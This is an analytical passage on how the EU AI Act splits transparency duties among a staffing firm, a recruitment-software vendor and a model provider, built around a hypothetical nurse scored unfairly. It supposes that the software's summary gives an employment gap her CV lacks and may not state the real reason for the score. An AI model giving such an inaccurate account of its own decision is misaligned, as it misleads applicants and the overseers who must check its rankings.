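Suppose a staffing firm in Lyon ranks job applicants with a vendor's software, which runs on a third company's closed model through an API. The firm is the deployer, the vendor is the system provider, and the third company is the model provider. A nurse with 12 years' experience scores 31 out of 100. The software's summary gives an employment gap as the reason, but her CV shows no gap.

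The recruiter can overrule the score, as Article 14 requires, but can't tell what went wrong. The model may have misread a date, or the vendor's instructions may penalise part-time work. The summary may also not give the real reason for the score. If so, other applicants with more plausible summaries may have been ranked unfairly too. If the nurse is rejected and this significantly affects her, Article 86 lets her ask the firm to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision.

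Once the high-risk rules apply to recruitment software in December 2027, the law will divide up the information as follows:

| What would help the firm | What the law requires | What it leaves to contract |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, known risks and oversight instructions | The vendor gives them to the firm. | Extra tests on the firm's own applicants |
| Logs of the ranking | The vendor builds in logging and, where relevant, explains how to use the logs. Each company keeps the logs it controls. | A copy of the logs on the vendor's servers |
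| The model's capabilities and limits | The model provider gives documentation to the vendor. | Passing it on to the firm |
| Technical access to the model | The vendor and the model provider agree in writing on the access needed for compliance. | The exact form of access, and any access for the firm |
| Raw reasoning, token probabilities or activations for the nurse's application | No express duty to hand them over | Access for the firm or its auditor |

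The vendor's best argument for deeper access rests on the written agreement required by Article 25(4). The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply fully with the Act. The vendor could argue that it can't explain or correct the system's rankings without the raw reasoning. The model provider could reply that accuracy tests, complete input logs and a human who can overrule the score are enough. The model provider's reading fits the text better, because no article lists raw reasoning among the things a deployer must receive. But its position would be much weaker if the vendor could show that it couldn't meet a particular legal requirement without the raw reasoning.

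The Digital Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. A model provider can still avoid the duty by refusing to sell its model for recruitment.

If the firm used a general chatbot to rank applicants instead of buying recruitment software, it would change the chatbot's purpose and could become the provider of a high-risk system, with the vendor's duties. The chatbot's original provider would then have to supply documentation, describe known failures and give targeted technical access for testing, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The original provider would not have these duties if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. A sentence in its terms of use might be enough.

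Neither the AI Office's powers nor the US state laws give the firm a right to the reasoning. The firm therefore needs a contract that requires the vendor to report the exact model version with every score and to obtain the raw reasoning for disputed decisions. To meet those requirements, the vendor needs matching terms from the model provider, including how long the provider will keep the reasoning.

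If the model provider refuses, the firm can test the software from the outside. It could submit the nurse's CV several times with the dates in different formats, then with her part-time job changed to full-time, and compare the scores. A large, consistent difference would reveal a problem, though there may be others. If the firm has reason to believe that the software puts applicants' rights at risk, Article 26 requires it to inform the vendor and the authorities and stop using the software, even if nobody can explain the score.
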